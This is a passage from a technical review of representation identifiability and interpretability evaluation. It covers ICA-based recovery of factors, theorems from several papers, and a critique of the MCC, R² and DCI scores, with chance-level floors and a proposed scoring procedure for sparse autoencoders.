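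The constant c makes the bound very loose. For three coordinates, c is about 18.8, so L = 0.1 allows an error of more than eight diameters, which rules nothing out. The bound falls below one diameter only when L is below about 0.0014, and c does not shrink as coordinates are added. Theorem 1 explains why less distortion should produce more agreement, but it does not give a usable error bound for a large network.

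The theorem's assumptions are also hard to check. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that L is difficult to measure. One can estimate the distortion at sampled points, but the theorem requires a bound that holds everywhere. Other assumptions look false for common models. A classifier's later layers may discard information irrelevant to its answer, such as the background of a picture, in which case they are not one-to-one. There are only finitely many texts of limited length, so their representations are separate points and cannot fill a convex region.

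Applying the proof to language models leaves a further gap, because the proof needs identical outputs and Roeder and colleagues' theorem makes the last layers equal only up to a linear map. That map can stretch some directions far more than others, so the middle layers need not agree up to a rigid map. Treating the centred logits as the output would make the outputs identical, but L would then have to include the distortion caused by the unembedding.

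The qualitative prediction did hold in a small test. Nelson and colleagues trained pairs of autoencoders to compress images of handwritten digits into two codes, and varied how much the decoder could distort distances. Pairs with less distortion agreed better even when they reconstructed the digits poorly, which is another sign that codes can be consistent without being good.

### Removing the rotation with ICA

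Theorem 2 covers any representation that two runs reproduce up to an invertible linear map, with an error of at most ε. The user first whitens the codes, so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. This reduces the linear ambiguity to a rotation, which ICA then determines by maximising a score of non-normality. After both steps, the runs agree up to the order and sign of the coordinates, with an error of at most Kε + K′ε².

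A small disturbance of the data moves a sharp peak of the ICA score only slightly. K and K′ grow as the peak flattens. Normally distributed codes give no peak, so the theorem does not cover them. The covariance matrix of the codes must also have no eigenvalues near zero, which a user can check by computing them. Running ICA from several starting points partly checks whether there is a single clear peak.

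The theorem does not require the factors to be independent, so it guarantees only that ICA will return the same directions each time. These directions may be mixtures of factors.

### How closely trained models agree

Nelson and colleagues made four comparisons between separately trained models, including the earlier ResNet-18 comparison. Errors are again given as fractions of the diameter. For the ICA column, they applied ICA to each representation and then matched the resulting codes by order and sign. Masked autoencoders learn to fill in hidden parts of an image.

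| Pair of models | Order and sign only | Rigid map | Linear map | ICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, a language model | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| Masked autoencoders, pair A | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 | 0.145 |
| Masked autoencoders, pair B | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.048 | 0.175 |
| ResNet-18, an image classifier | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 | 0.312 |

An error of 0.131 does not establish that the linear alignment of language models is excellent, as Nelson and colleagues describe it. It is about three times the error of the masked autoencoders. It is also hard to interpret, because the error is divided by the diameter of the representations, which depends on the two most distant points. Suppose most representations lie about 1 unit from their mean, but a few outliers increase the diameter to 7. A useless map that always returned the mean would then score about 0.14, barely worse than Pythia's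 linear map. Without outliers, the diameter in a space of many dimensions would be nearer 1.4, the same map would score about 0.7, and 0.131 would be good agreement. Nelson and colleagues do not report this map's score, so the reader cannot tell which case applies.

They also fitted and scored the maps on the same data, which favours the linear map because it has the most freedom. Even so, the linear map reduced Pythia's error by only 13% compared with the rigid map. For the masked autoencoders, the reductions were 67% and 54%. The theory would suggest the reverse, since it predicts only a linear relation for the last layer of a language model and a nearly rigid one for masked autoencoders.

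ICA helped least in Pythia, where it achieved a quarter of the improvement that the best rigid map gives over matching by order and sign, compared with 59% in the best autoencoder pair. ICA directions interpreted in one Pythia model are therefore unlikely to match those in its twin. The measurements for Pythia and ResNet-18 come from the last layer before the output, so they do not test the theorem about middle layers in those models.

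Another approach is to look for quantities that stay the same under any change of coordinates. Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, approximate the step from one layer to the next by a linear map on functions of the activations. The eigenvalues of such a map are the same in any coordinates. If the step keeps the chosen functions within their span, the error in eigenvalues estimated from M samples shrinks like 1/√M. But the eigenvalues are not readable features. The associated directions predicted the effects of removing parts of a model less well than principal components did, and the method classed two training runs of one architecture as different models. Dhor and Chen conclude that the identifiable object differs from the legible one.

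### Adding assumptions about the world

Theorem 3 of Nelson and colleagues extends the result to the true factors by treating the real generator as another decoder. It assumes that the factors are independent and not normally distributed, and that the generator is smooth and one-to-one and changes distances by a factor of at most 1 + δ. The model must reconstruct its inputs perfectly, and its decoder must have similarly low distortion. The map T then connects the model's codes to the true factors instead of to the codes of another run. T is nearly rigid by the same argument as in Theorem 1, and ICA removes the rotation. The error bound again depends on the distortion and has the same loose constant.

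A white square on a black background illustrates low distortion. Moving the square slightly to the right turns a thin strip of pixels white on one side and an equal strip black on the other. The amount of change is the same wherever the square is, so equal steps in position produce equal steps along the set of images. If the size also varies, a larger square changes more pixels per step. When the largest square is four times as wide as the smallest, the distortion factor is 2, far above what the bound allows. Occlusion is worse because if one object can disappear behind another, two settings of the factors can give the same picture, and the generator is no longer one-to-one.

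Nelson and colleagues tested the recipe on four image sets with known factors by training plain autoencoders and applying ICA to the codes. Their main score, modularity, measures how far each code depends on only one factor, on a scale from 0 to 1. ICA raised the average from 0.39 to 0.65, above three autoencoder methods designed for disentanglement, which scored between 0.54 and 0.59. The gain was largest on Shapes3D, a set of simple rendered scenes, where modularity rose from 0.34 to 0.79. On MPI3D, a set of photographs of a real robot arm, it rose only from 0.42 to 0.44.

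These results show that a small amount of computation after training can separate factors in some models, but they do not show that a user could do this without knowing the true factors. Nelson and colleagues used the true factors to select training settings, following earlier work. They also skipped whitening because the autoencoders had twice as many codes as factors, so their procedure differed from the theorem's. QLAE, a method with discrete codes that they list separately, had higher modularity on all four datasets. They also applied ICA to a large cell-microscopy model, where their evidence comes from a practical prediction task.

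### Factors from a classification task

Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2025) show in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process* that ordinary classification can also recover factors under the right conditions. They assume that the factors form a vector z of length 1, and that each class c has its own central vector v_c. Within a class, z follows a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the counterpart on a sphere of a round normal distribution, with density proportional to exp(κ v_c·z), where κ sets how tightly the class clusters around its centre. They also assume that the generator is one-to-one, that the classes are numerous and well spread, and that training reaches the best possible loss.

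When the classes are equally common, the argument used for pairs of models also works with the data-generating process in place of the second model. The true log-probability ratio between classes c and 0 is κ(v_c − v₀)·z, which is linear in the factors. A perfectly trained classifier must reproduce this ratio, and the classifier's ratio is linear in its representation f(x). With enough classes, the two ratios can match only if f(x) = Az for some fixed matrix A. The labels need not describe the factors that the representation recovers, and the theorem holds even if every training image has its own label.

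The theory again guarantees recovery only up to a linear transformation, so the codes may mix the factors. In simulations that met the assumptions, with five factors and 100 classes, a linear map from the representation explained 99.8% of the variance in the factors. It explained 82% with 20 factors, and about 66% with five factors and very tight classes. Meeting the assumptions therefore does not ensure good recovery from finite data and imperfect training. When the factors were normally distributed, which violates the assumptions, the map still explained 99.6% of the variance, but it explained only 85% when they followed a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails.

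On rendered images, networks trained only to name an object's category also represented other factors. In Shapes3D, the correlation between an object's true size and a linear prediction of it was 0.99 from the trained network and 0.21 from the raw pixels. For horizontal position in dSprites, a dataset of simple shapes, the pixels alone gave 0.92, so the network's 0.99 is less impressive. These networks had 512 coordinates for a handful of factors, so the linear prediction could use far more coordinates than the theorem allows.

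A user can test the theorem's assumptions only indirectly, because nobody can observe how the unknown factors cluster around class centres. Under the theorem, the representations are a linear map of factors that lie on a sphere, so they should lie on the surface of an ellipsoid. If they do not, an assumption or the training has failed, but the assumptions may be wrong even if the representations pass this test.

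### Concepts in a given network

Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues start with a fixed encoder in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (2023), the work closest to post-hoc practice. They were the first to raise the question of identifiability for methods that search a trained network for concepts without labels. They assume that the network's embedding e is already a linear function of the K factors z, e = Dz, where D is an unknown invertible matrix. They then look for a matrix M that makes Me equal to the factors up to order and scale.

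The paper applies two classical results to this setting. PCA finds the right M if the factors are uncorrelated, have unequal variances and lie along perpendicular directions. ICA allows any directions, but needs independent factors, at most one of which is normally distributed. Real concepts often meet neither set of conditions. In the paper's main example, a classifier mistakes a traffic light at night for a jack-o'-lantern, because most training pictures of jack-o'-lanterns have dark backgrounds. An explanation has to separate darkness from jack-o'-lanterns even though the two are correlated.

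Their two new methods use how each factor affects the image instead of how the factor is distributed. Disjoint mechanism analysis (DMA) assumes that, in any image, small changes in different factors affect different pixels, as when one factor controls a bird's wings and another its head. It also requires a "faithful" encoder, one that represents the factors linearly and ignores any small change in the image that no factor could have caused.

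Under these assumptions, the gradient of each code with respect to the pixels is a weighted sum of the factors' separate pixel patterns. DMA searches for K new codes whose gradients do not overlap. If two new codes shared a pattern, their gradients would overlap, so each pattern can appear in only one code. Since there are K independent codes and K patterns, each code must contain exactly one pattern and so follows one factor. The argument does not depend on the factors' distribution, so they can be correlated or normally distributed.

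Independent mechanism analysis (IMA) requires only that the patterns be perpendicular. In the disc example from the earlier sections, position and brightness both affect pixels at the disc's edge, so their patterns overlap and DMA does not apply. But a small move to the right brightens one edge and darkens the other equally, while a rise in brightness affects both edges in the same way. The pixel-by-pixel products of the two patterns therefore sum to zero, so the patterns are perpendicular, as IMA requires.

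IMA needs one more condition, because the sum and difference of two perpendicular patterns of equal length are also perpendicular. The relative strength of the factors' effects must change between at least two images. A disc on a black background meets this condition, since moving a bright disc changes the pixels more than moving a faint one, while adding a unit of brightness has the same effect on both.

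Leemann and colleagues confirmed the theory on two artificial image sets. They scored the results with DCI, which measures from 0 to 1 how closely codes and factors correspond one to one. On images of four separate bars, DMA scored 1.00, while IMA scored 0.24 because the relative strengths never changed. On images of a single bar that varied in colour, width and position, IMA scored 1.00 and DMA 0.26. A user who picks the wrong method can therefore get a badly mixed answer, and on the four-bar images the IMA criterion would not reveal the error, since wrong mixtures satisfy it as well as the right one.

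Leemann and colleagues trained four kinds of autoencoder on Shapes3D with each of three pairs of factors correlated. The reported gain of up to 29% comes from the best of these 12 combinations, in which floor colour and background colour were correlated and DMA raised the DCI score from 0.497 to 0.641. ICA reached 0.574 on the same codes, so DMA scored 12% higher than ICA. Across all 12 combinations, DMA improved on the original codes by about 9% on average, but in one case it lowered the score by 22%.

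In a classification network, ICA scored higher than DMA when the factors were uncorrelated (0.652 against 0.369). DMA scored higher at a moderately strong correlation (0.392 against 0.311), though both of those scores are low. Leemann and colleagues suggest using ICA when there is evidence that the factors are independent, but a user without labels may not have that evidence. They also applied DMA to a bird classifier and found readable directions, such as one from black to white plumage, but they had no true factors to compare them with.

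Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *From Causal to Concept-Based Representation Learning*, aim to recover only chosen concepts rather than all the underlying factors. They define a concept as a linear function of those factors. They get the extra information needed for identifiability from several data sets, each of which favours particular values of a concept, such as a set of texts selected for being in French. If these data sets differ enough, the chosen concepts are identifiable even though the remaining factors are not. A user can collect such data for an already-trained model, but must know the concepts in advance and trust that the data were selected only for those concepts and not for anything correlated with them.

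### Assumptions that only the factors could confirm

Some violations of these assumptions are detectable. If no linear map makes the codes independent, then either the factors are dependent or the network mixes them nonlinearly, and the ICA guarantee does not apply. But finding independent codes does not prove that the assumptions hold. Darmois's construction with height and weight shows that a nonlinear encoder can produce independent codes from dependent quantities, and linear ICA on top of such an encoder would leave those codes unchanged.

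Whether a generator meets the low-distortion condition depends on how we measure the factors. If we replace the disc's position z₁ with z₁³, every picture stays the same, but equal steps in the new factor no longer produce equal changes in the image. The assumption of linear encoding, e = Dz, also depends on this choice. In both cases, the theorem recovers the factors on the scales that make its assumptions true, and we cannot tell from the observations whether a person would choose those scales.

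Leemann and colleagues assume a faithful encoder, which is equally hard to confirm. A user can compute how the codes respond to each pixel, but needs the generator to know which responses correspond to real factors. A response to image noise could look like a response to an unlisted factor. Most of these theorems also take the number of factors as given. Text doesn't even have a plausible generator to examine. Tokens are discrete, so pixel gradients have no direct counterpart, and nobody has shown that distances between sentences match distances between meanings.

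## Scoring features against labelled factors

When people have recorded the true values of a few factors, such as the position of each disc or the language of each sentence, evaluators can compare the codes with these labels without relying on a theorem's assumptions. They usually summarise the comparison in a single score. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 62 papers from major machine learning conferences between 2020 and 2025 on nonlinear ICA and causal representation learning, which looks for factors that influence one another. Of these papers, 25 used the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), nine used R² and two used DCI.

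### How the three scores work

Suppose there are n labelled examples, d labelled factors z₁, …, z_d and m codes c₁, …, c_m. MCC pairs each factor with a different code and averages the absolute correlations:

MCC = (1/d) max_π Σⱼ |corr(zⱼ, c_π(j))|.

Here π is the pairing, and the evaluator uses whichever pairing gives the highest average. Changing a code's units or flipping its sign doesn't affect the absolute value of its correlation with a factor. With ordinary (Pearson) correlation, MCC therefore reaches 1 only if each factor has a code that is a rescaled and possibly shifted copy of it, which is the permutation-and-rescaling class plus shifts. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) also reports two looser versions. One uses Spearman correlation, which compares ranks, so a code can get full marks if it always rises or always falls as one factor increases. This fits the elementwise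 class. The other uses the randomized dependence coefficient, which is unaffected by nonlinear changes to individual factors more generally.

R² measures how well all the codes together predict each factor. The evaluator fits a regression that turns the codes into a prediction ẑⱼ and computes

R²ⱼ = 1 − Σ(zⱼ − ẑⱼ)² / Σ(zⱼ − z̄ⱼ)²,

where the sums run over the examples and z̄ⱼ is the factor's mean. The reported score is usually the average over factors. A linear regression can undo any invertible linear mixture, so linear R² targets the affine class. With a small neural network as the regression, R² measures whether the information is present in a form that the network can extract.

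Cian Eastwood and Christopher Williams introduced DCI, which stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, in 2018. The evaluator trains a probe to predict each factor from all the codes and records how important each code was. Let aᵢⱼ ≥ 0 be the importance of code i for factor j, and let pᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ / Σₖ aᵢₖ be the share of code i's importance that goes to factor j. The disentanglement of code i is

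Dᵢ = 1 + (Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log pᵢⱼ) / log d,

and the overall score D averages the Dᵢ, weighting each code by its share of the total importance. A code that matters for only one factor scores 1, and one that matters equally for all of them scores 0. The scale is steep. With two factors, a code that has 90% of its importance for position and 10% for brightness scores only 0.53. Completeness applies the same calculation to each factor, to see whether one code or many predict it, and informativeness is the accuracy of the predictions. The probe needs a good deal of data: *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) describes fitting gradient-boosted trees to 10,000 labelled examples and testing them on another 5,000.

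The pairs of disc codes used earlier to illustrate the three equivalence classes show how the scores differ. If position z₁ and brightness z₂ are independent and have standard normal distributions, the scores with unlimited data are:

| Two codes | MCC (Pearson) | MCC (Spearman) | Linear R² | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2z₂ and −z₁ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| exp(z₂) and z₁ + z₁³ | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
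| z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂ + 1 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

A Pearson MCC of 0.81 can come from codes that separate the factors perfectly but on a nonlinear scale, while codes that don't separate the factors at all can have an R² of 1. Reporting several scores helps tell these cases apart.

Disentanglement alone is not enough, because a code that carries only a faint trace of position, and nothing about brightness, also scores 1. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) shows that if there are as many codes as factors, all with variance 1, and all three DCI scores equal 1 with a linear probe, then the codes are the factors up to order and sign. With a suitable nonlinear probe, the codes are the factors up to order and an invertible function of each. The nonlinear result requires an importance measure that is zero exactly when the probe ignores a code, and many common measures lack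 that property.

### Testing the scores on encoders with known answers

Joshi and colleagues tested the scores by building encoders instead of training them, so they knew exactly what each one had recovered. Some of their encoders copied each factor to its own code, with or without a nonlinear change of scale. Others mixed the factors linearly, dropped some, or spread each factor over several codes, and one produced random numbers. They ran these encoders on factors that were independent, correlated or related by exact laws.

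They proposed four properties that a good score should have. Their verdicts on the three main scores were:

| Desired property | MCC | R² | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on the encoder, not on correlations between the factors | No | Yes | Partly |
| Equals 1 when the codes recover every independently varying factor, and is lower otherwise | No | Partly | Partly |
| Stays the same when an equally good encoder has more codes | No | No | No |
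| Is close to 0 for an encoder that carries no information | No | Yes | Partly |

None of the six scores in their full comparison has all four properties, but some verdicts, including the "yes" for R² in the first row, depend on details of the set-up.

### Correlated factors

One of their examples can be worked out by hand. Let Z₁, Z₂ and Z₃ be factors with variance 1, where Z₂ and Z₃ have a correlation of ρ and Z₁ is uncorrelated with both. Suppose that one code equals Z₁ and the other two both equal Z₂ + Z₃. The covariance of Z₂ with the sum is 1 + ρ, and the variance of the sum is 2 + 2ρ, so their correlation is

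(1 + ρ)/√(2 + 2ρ) = √((1 + ρ)/2).

The same holds for Z₃. One factor therefore has a perfect match and two have this one, which gives

MCC = (1 + 2√((1 + ρ)/2)) / 3.

The same encoder has an MCC of 0.80 when ρ = 0 and 0.98 when ρ = 0.9, though it never separates Z₂ from Z₃. Anyone who saw only the 0.98 would probably conclude that the encoder had recovered all three factors.

R² also rises. The codes explain all of the variance of Z₁ and a share (1 + ρ)/2 of the variance of Z₂ and of Z₃, so the mean R² is (2 + ρ)/3, which rises from 0.67 to 0.97 as ρ goes from 0 to 0.9. This encoder has lost the difference Z₂ − Z₃, and no regression can recover it, but the variance of that difference, 2(1 − ρ), falls from 2 to 0.2. R² measures prediction accurately here, but it depends on the correlation, contrary to the table.

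That conclusion holds only when the encoder preserves all the information in a form that the regression can use. If the second and third codes are Z₂ + ½Z₃ and ½Z₂ + Z₃, a linear regression can recover both factors exactly, so R² is 1 whatever the correlation ρ between Z₂ and Z₃. MCC still rises with the correlation, from 0.93 at ρ = 0 to 0.99 at ρ = 0.9.

Joshi and colleagues state as a general result that MCC approaches 1 for linearly entangled encoders as the correlation between factors approaches 1 or −1. Their derivation covers symmetric mixtures like the last one, and the result fails for others. For example, if the codes are the sum and difference of the disc's position and brightness, the sum has a correlation of √((1 + ρ)/2) with each factor, and the difference has one of √((1 − ρ)/2) in absolute value. MCC is the average of these two values, which falls from 0.71 at ρ = 0 to 0.60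 at ρ = 0.9. Correlation between factors can therefore distort MCC in either direction, although it raised the score in their simulations with random mixtures.

DCI disentanglement distinguished the separated encoder from the mixed one more clearly, but it was close to zero for almost any amount of mixing. Joshi and colleagues count this as a false negative, because a linear map could still recover every factor. A low score is correct for someone who needs each code to follow one factor, but it doesn't show whether the information is mixed or missing, so the evaluator also needs R² or informativeness.

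The same difficulty arises when one factor causes another. In *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025) consider a factor Z₂ = aZ₁ + e, where e is independent noise. A code that captures only Z₁ also predicts Z₂, and if the noise is small, it predicts Z₂ almost as well as it predicts Z₁. Yao, Huang and colleagues call R² a measure of predictability, not identifiability. They also say that MCC reaches 1 for a linear mixture of two factors, but the calculations above show that this holds only in a limiting case.

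In a simulation, they trained a code to follow only Z₁ among three causally related factors. They then compared it with an undertrained version and with one into which they had deliberately mixed the other two factors:

| Code | R² for Z₁ | R² for Z₂ | R² for Z₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well trained | 0.998 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Undertrained | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Deliberately mixed | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

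The good code predicts the two unwanted factors better than the deliberately mixed code does, so R² wrongly makes the good code look more contaminated.

Yao and colleagues propose a better test, a score called T-MEX. It checks whether each code still depends on each factor when all the other factors are held fixed, and counts the results that differ from the expected pattern. The three codes averaged 0.12, 1.18 and 2.00 such errors. For linear relationships, regressing the code on the factors, instead of the factors on the codes, gives much the same information. A code equal to Z₂ + Z₃ gets a coefficient of 1 for each of those factors at any correlation below 1, which exposes the mixing. However, the estimates become noisier as the correlation rises, and both methods need labels for every factor that might be mixed in. T-MEX is not a general replacement either, since Joshi and colleagues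 found that it does not fully satisfy any of their four properties.

### Dropped factors

An encoder may also capture some factors perfectly and omit the rest. In the experiments of Joshi and colleagues, MCC stayed at 1.0 even when the encoder captured only one of ten independent factors, because they averaged only over matched pairs. *CausalVerse* (2025), a benchmark of simulated scenes, divides by the number of true factors instead. If a factor without a code counts as zero, the same encoder scores 0.1. An MCC is hard to interpret without knowing which average was used.

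Mean R² behaves more sensibly, at about m/d when the encoder keeps m of d independent factors. If one factor is an exact function of another, such as z₂ = z₁³, an encoder can drop z₂ without losing information, and R² from a nonlinear regression stays close to 1. But when the dropped factor depended on two others jointly, as a resistor's voltage depends on its current and resistance, R² and DCI fell even though no information was lost, while MCC stayed at 1.0, as it did for every other omission. The drop in R² came from the fitted regression rather than the definition of R², since a sufficiently flexible regression with enough data would find the relationship.

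The paper's results for DCI are inconsistent. In its plot, disentanglement falls steadily as the encoder drops independent factors, but the appendix includes a proof that the score stays at 1 and uses this to explain the same plot. The likely cause is a difference in how the importances are scaled. In the appendix, a factor that no code can predict has almost no importance, so it drops out of the average. In the definition used by Eastwood and colleagues, the importances for each factor must add up to 1, even if the probe has found only noise.

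The second convention does produce a steady decline. Suppose that the encoder keeps m of d factors, and that the meaningless importance of each dropped factor is spread evenly over the m codes. Each code then has an importance of 1 for its own factor and 1/m for each of the d − m dropped ones. Putting these into the formula for D gives

D = (m/d) × (log m / log d).

With ten factors, D is 0.86 when the encoder keeps nine of them and 0.35 when it keeps five, even though every remaining code is perfect. Under the convention in the appendix, D would be 1 in both cases. Software packages use different conventions, so evaluators should check which one theirs follows.

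Exact laws relating factors can also lower the score of a perfect encoder. If z₂ = z₁³ and each factor has its own code, a nonlinear probe can predict either factor from either code. The probe may divide importance between the two codes, which makes both look mixed.

### More codes than factors

An SAE may have tens of thousands of codes, while evaluators may have labels for only ten factors. *CausalVerse* handles the extra codes by computing MCC only on those that best match the true factors. This works well if a single code follows each factor, but not if the representation spreads a factor over several codes, as when two codes hold the sine and cosine of an angle. Joshi and colleagues tested such distributed codes and found that MCC fell from about 0.85 with two codes per factor to about 0.65 with ten, even though each factor's codes together still determined it.

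If a factor is spread evenly over its range and ten codes each switch on in a different tenth of it, the codes together locate the factor to within a tenth of its range. However, the best single code has a correlation of only 0.52 with the factor.

DCI had the opposite problem. It correctly stayed near 1 for distributed codes. But when every code was a linear mixture of five factors, it rose from about 0.42 to about 0.80 as the number of codes per factor increased from 1.5 to 10, even though the larger encoder was no less entangled. Among 50 random mixtures, a few are likely to lie close to a single factor, and a probe can rely mostly on those. Because DCI weights codes by importance, the many mixed codes that the probe barely uses have little effect on the score.

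The paper's account of R² is inconsistent here too. According to the main text, all the scores separated entangled from disentangled encoders when there were twice as many codes as factors. A linear R² cannot do this because it equals 1 for both, and according to the plot's caption, only MCC and DCI did. The same caption puts R² near 1 for every overcomplete encoder that keeps the factors separate. In another plot, R² collapses for an encoder that adds nonlinear mixtures to one good code per factor. This collapse must come from estimation error, because with unlimited data the regression could give the extra codes zero weight and R² would not fall. The paper also describes the regression as linear in one place and nonlinear in another.

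In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) faced the problem of surplus codes in real models. They trained SAEs on the outputs of two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, and compared the codes with human labels, including 312 bird attributes. For each attribute, they found the code whose on-off pattern best matched the label. They measured the match by F1, which combines the share of the code's activations that are correct with the share of labelled images on which it activates. They then matched labels to groups of up to three codes, counting a group as active if any member was.

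The groups consistently matched the labels better than single codes did. This "any member" rule suits a concept that the SAE has divided into cases, such as French news and French recipes, but not one that is the overlap of two codes. Klotz and colleagues motivate the rule with the example of "striped belly", but a group containing a code for stripes and a code for bellies would match images with either feature. Even with groups, the SAEs scored well below classifiers trained directly on the image models' outputs, so they had isolated only part of the available information.

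### Scores that arise by chance

With enough codes, some will match a factor by accident. Suppose that the codes have nothing to do with the factors. Over n examples, the correlation between a given code and a factor is then approximately normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n. The chance that its absolute value exceeds t is at most about exp(−nt²/2), so among m codes the expected number above t is at most about m·exp(−nt²/2). Setting this equal to 1 and solving for t gives

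t = √(2 log m / n),

with the natural logarithm. This is roughly the best correlation that one factor can find among m irrelevant codes. If there are many more codes than factors, they rarely compete for the same code, so MCC has about the same chance floor. The number of factors makes little difference. *Limiting Laws of Coherence of Random Matrices* (2011) treats such maxima rigorously.

Joshi and colleagues derive this formula and then recommend a simpler rule, that MCC is unreliable whenever m/n is above 0.1. The formula does not support a rule based on the ratio alone:

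| Codes (m) | Examples (n) | m/n | Chance floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.48 |
| 4,096 | 40,960 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 4.1 | 0.13 |
| 4,096 | 300 | 13.7 | 0.24 |

Their table lists floors of 0.21, 0.30, 0.48 and 0.68 for ratios of codes to examples of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, but these values are specific to ten codes. Ten codes with 100 examples are just within their limit. A language model layer with 4,096 coordinates and 300 labelled sentences is far beyond it, yet its floor is only slightly higher. Lowering the floor to 0.1 takes about 460 examples for ten codes and about 1,660 for 4,096.

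In their experiments, random encoders scored much higher than these floors, for example about 0.83 at a ratio of 0.5. They attribute the gap to the approximation, but its error is too small to explain it. For normal data, the squared correlation between unrelated quantities follows a beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and (n − 2)/2, a classical result that *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017) restates. With ten codes and 20 examples, this distribution gives an average best match of about 0.42, and more codes at the same ratio give a lower average, so something else in their set-up must have raised the scores.

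The ratio of codes to examples does matter for R² when the evaluator fits and scores a linear regression on the same examples. For m irrelevant codes and n examples of normal data, the expected R² is then m/(n − 1), and with n − 1 codes or more the fit is usually perfect. Scoring on held-out examples removes this inflation, which is why R² stayed near zero for random encoders in their tests. The same precaution helps with MCC, where an evaluator can choose the pairing on half of the examples and compute the correlations on the other half.

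The normal approximation fails for SAE codes because most are zero on most examples. Suppose a concept appears in two of 1,000 texts, and 1,000 irrelevant codes are each active on two texts at random. A code that shares one text with the concept has a correlation of about 0.5 with it. Each code has only a 0.4% chance of doing so, but there is a 98% chance that at least one of the 1,000 will. The formula would give a floor of 0.12, well below the 0.5 that chance usually produces.

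Shuffling the labels gives a chance-level floor for the score without a formula. The evaluator keeps the codes fixed and randomly reassigns whole sets of labels among the examples. This removes any link between codes and factors but preserves the correlations among the factors, the rarity of the codes and the values of m, n and d. Repeating the shuffle a few hundred times gives the distribution of scores expected by chance.

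*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) uses shuffling in this way to compare representations of different models. It sets scores below a high percentile of the shuffled scores to zero and rescales the rest so that a perfect score remains 1. For example, if the 95th percentile were 0.24, a linear rescaling would turn an observed score of 0.50 into 0.34. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that when the real score is the maximum over several comparisons, each shuffled score must be a maximum as well. For MCC, this means the evaluator has to find the best pairing again after every shuffle, since reusing the original pairing would make the floor far too low. Similarly, if the real score comes from the best group of codes, the evaluator has to search for the best group again after every shuffle. *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (2015) studies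 the largest chance correlation between an outcome and the best combination of several variables, which is at least as large as the correlation with the best single variable.

Shuffling assumes that the examples are interchangeable. Sentences from the same document usually are not, so an evaluator should move whole documents together where possible. A score above the shuffled range shows only that the codes have some relation to the labels, so the entangled code Z₂ + Z₃ would pass easily.

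### Labels for only a few concepts

In benchmarks with artificial data, every factor is labelled. For a trained language model, evaluators may have labels for French, past tense and a few other concepts, but not for the thousands of others the model represents. A high score then applies only to the labelled concepts and the codes matched to them. If an SAE has 65,536 codes and three of them match three concepts, the score contains no information about the other 65,533.

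Missing labels can also hide mixing in the codes that do match. Suppose a code responds equally to French and tennis, but evaluators have labels only for French and past tense. The code helps predict French but not past tense, so its DCI disentanglement is 1. Its correlation with French would be only about 0.71 if French and tennis were independent and equally variable, but evaluators could easily attribute that to noise or a nonlinear scale. If most of the French texts in the sample were about tennis, the correlation would be high too.

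The labels are proxies for the true factors. People may disagree about them, or a program may have assigned them using a shortcut. If a label has a correlation of 0.9 with the true factor, a code that follows the factor perfectly scores 0.9. If a language-detection program relies on accented letters, a code for accented letters can score higher than one for French. Klotz and colleagues note that the quality and detail of the annotations limit their results. They also found that codes that matched the labels better did not always respond correctly to edited images. On bird images, one type of SAE matched the labels better as its dictionary grew to 2,048 codes, but its responses to the edits got sharply worse.

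### A procedure for scoring

Joshi and colleagues give a checklist for choosing and interpreting scores. The steps below keep its main advice but replace its rule about m/n with shuffling. They also differ on R², which the checklist recommends over other scores when factors are correlated. A linear R² tests only the affine class, so it cannot show that any single code follows one factor.

1. Choose the score that fits the class of allowed changes fixed beforehand: Pearson MCC for order and scale, Spearman MCC for a separate monotone change of each factor, and linear R² for any invertible linear mixture. Add DCI if there are enough examples. In the simulations of Joshi and colleagues, MCC was stable from about 100 examples in most settings, and DCI needed about 500.
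2. Record m, n and d, how the labels were made, and how often each concept and each matched code is active. If a concept appears in only a handful of examples, collect more before scoring it.
3. Compute the correlations among the labelled factors. If some are strong, regress each matched code on all the labelled factors to see whether it depends on more than one.
4. Choose pairings and fit regressions on one part of the data, and compute the scores on another.
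5. Publish the full table of correlations between factors and matched codes along with the average. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025) reports both the average correlation of the matched pairs and the largest correlation outside them, which makes mixing easier to see.
6. Shuffle the labels at the actual m, n and d, repeat the whole procedure each time, including the choice of codes, and report the range of shuffled scores next to the real one.
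7. If a factor has a high R² but no good single match, try small groups of codes, and allow the same groups in the shuffled runs.
8. Report how the average treats factors without a code, how the DCI importances are scaled, and which concepts had labels. Limit the conclusion to those concepts.

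## Trying the method on known factors and against random controls

Labels usually cover only a few of an SAE's codes. To learn how far to trust the rest, evaluators can test the extraction method itself. They can run it on data where they know every factor and count how many it finds. They can also compare its scores on the real model with those of a control that could not have learned the answer, such as an SAE with random atoms. If the control scores equally well, a high score is not evidence that the method has found the right features.

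### Planted directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions. They drew each direction fᵢ at random and computed

x = Σ bᵢ cᵢ fᵢ,

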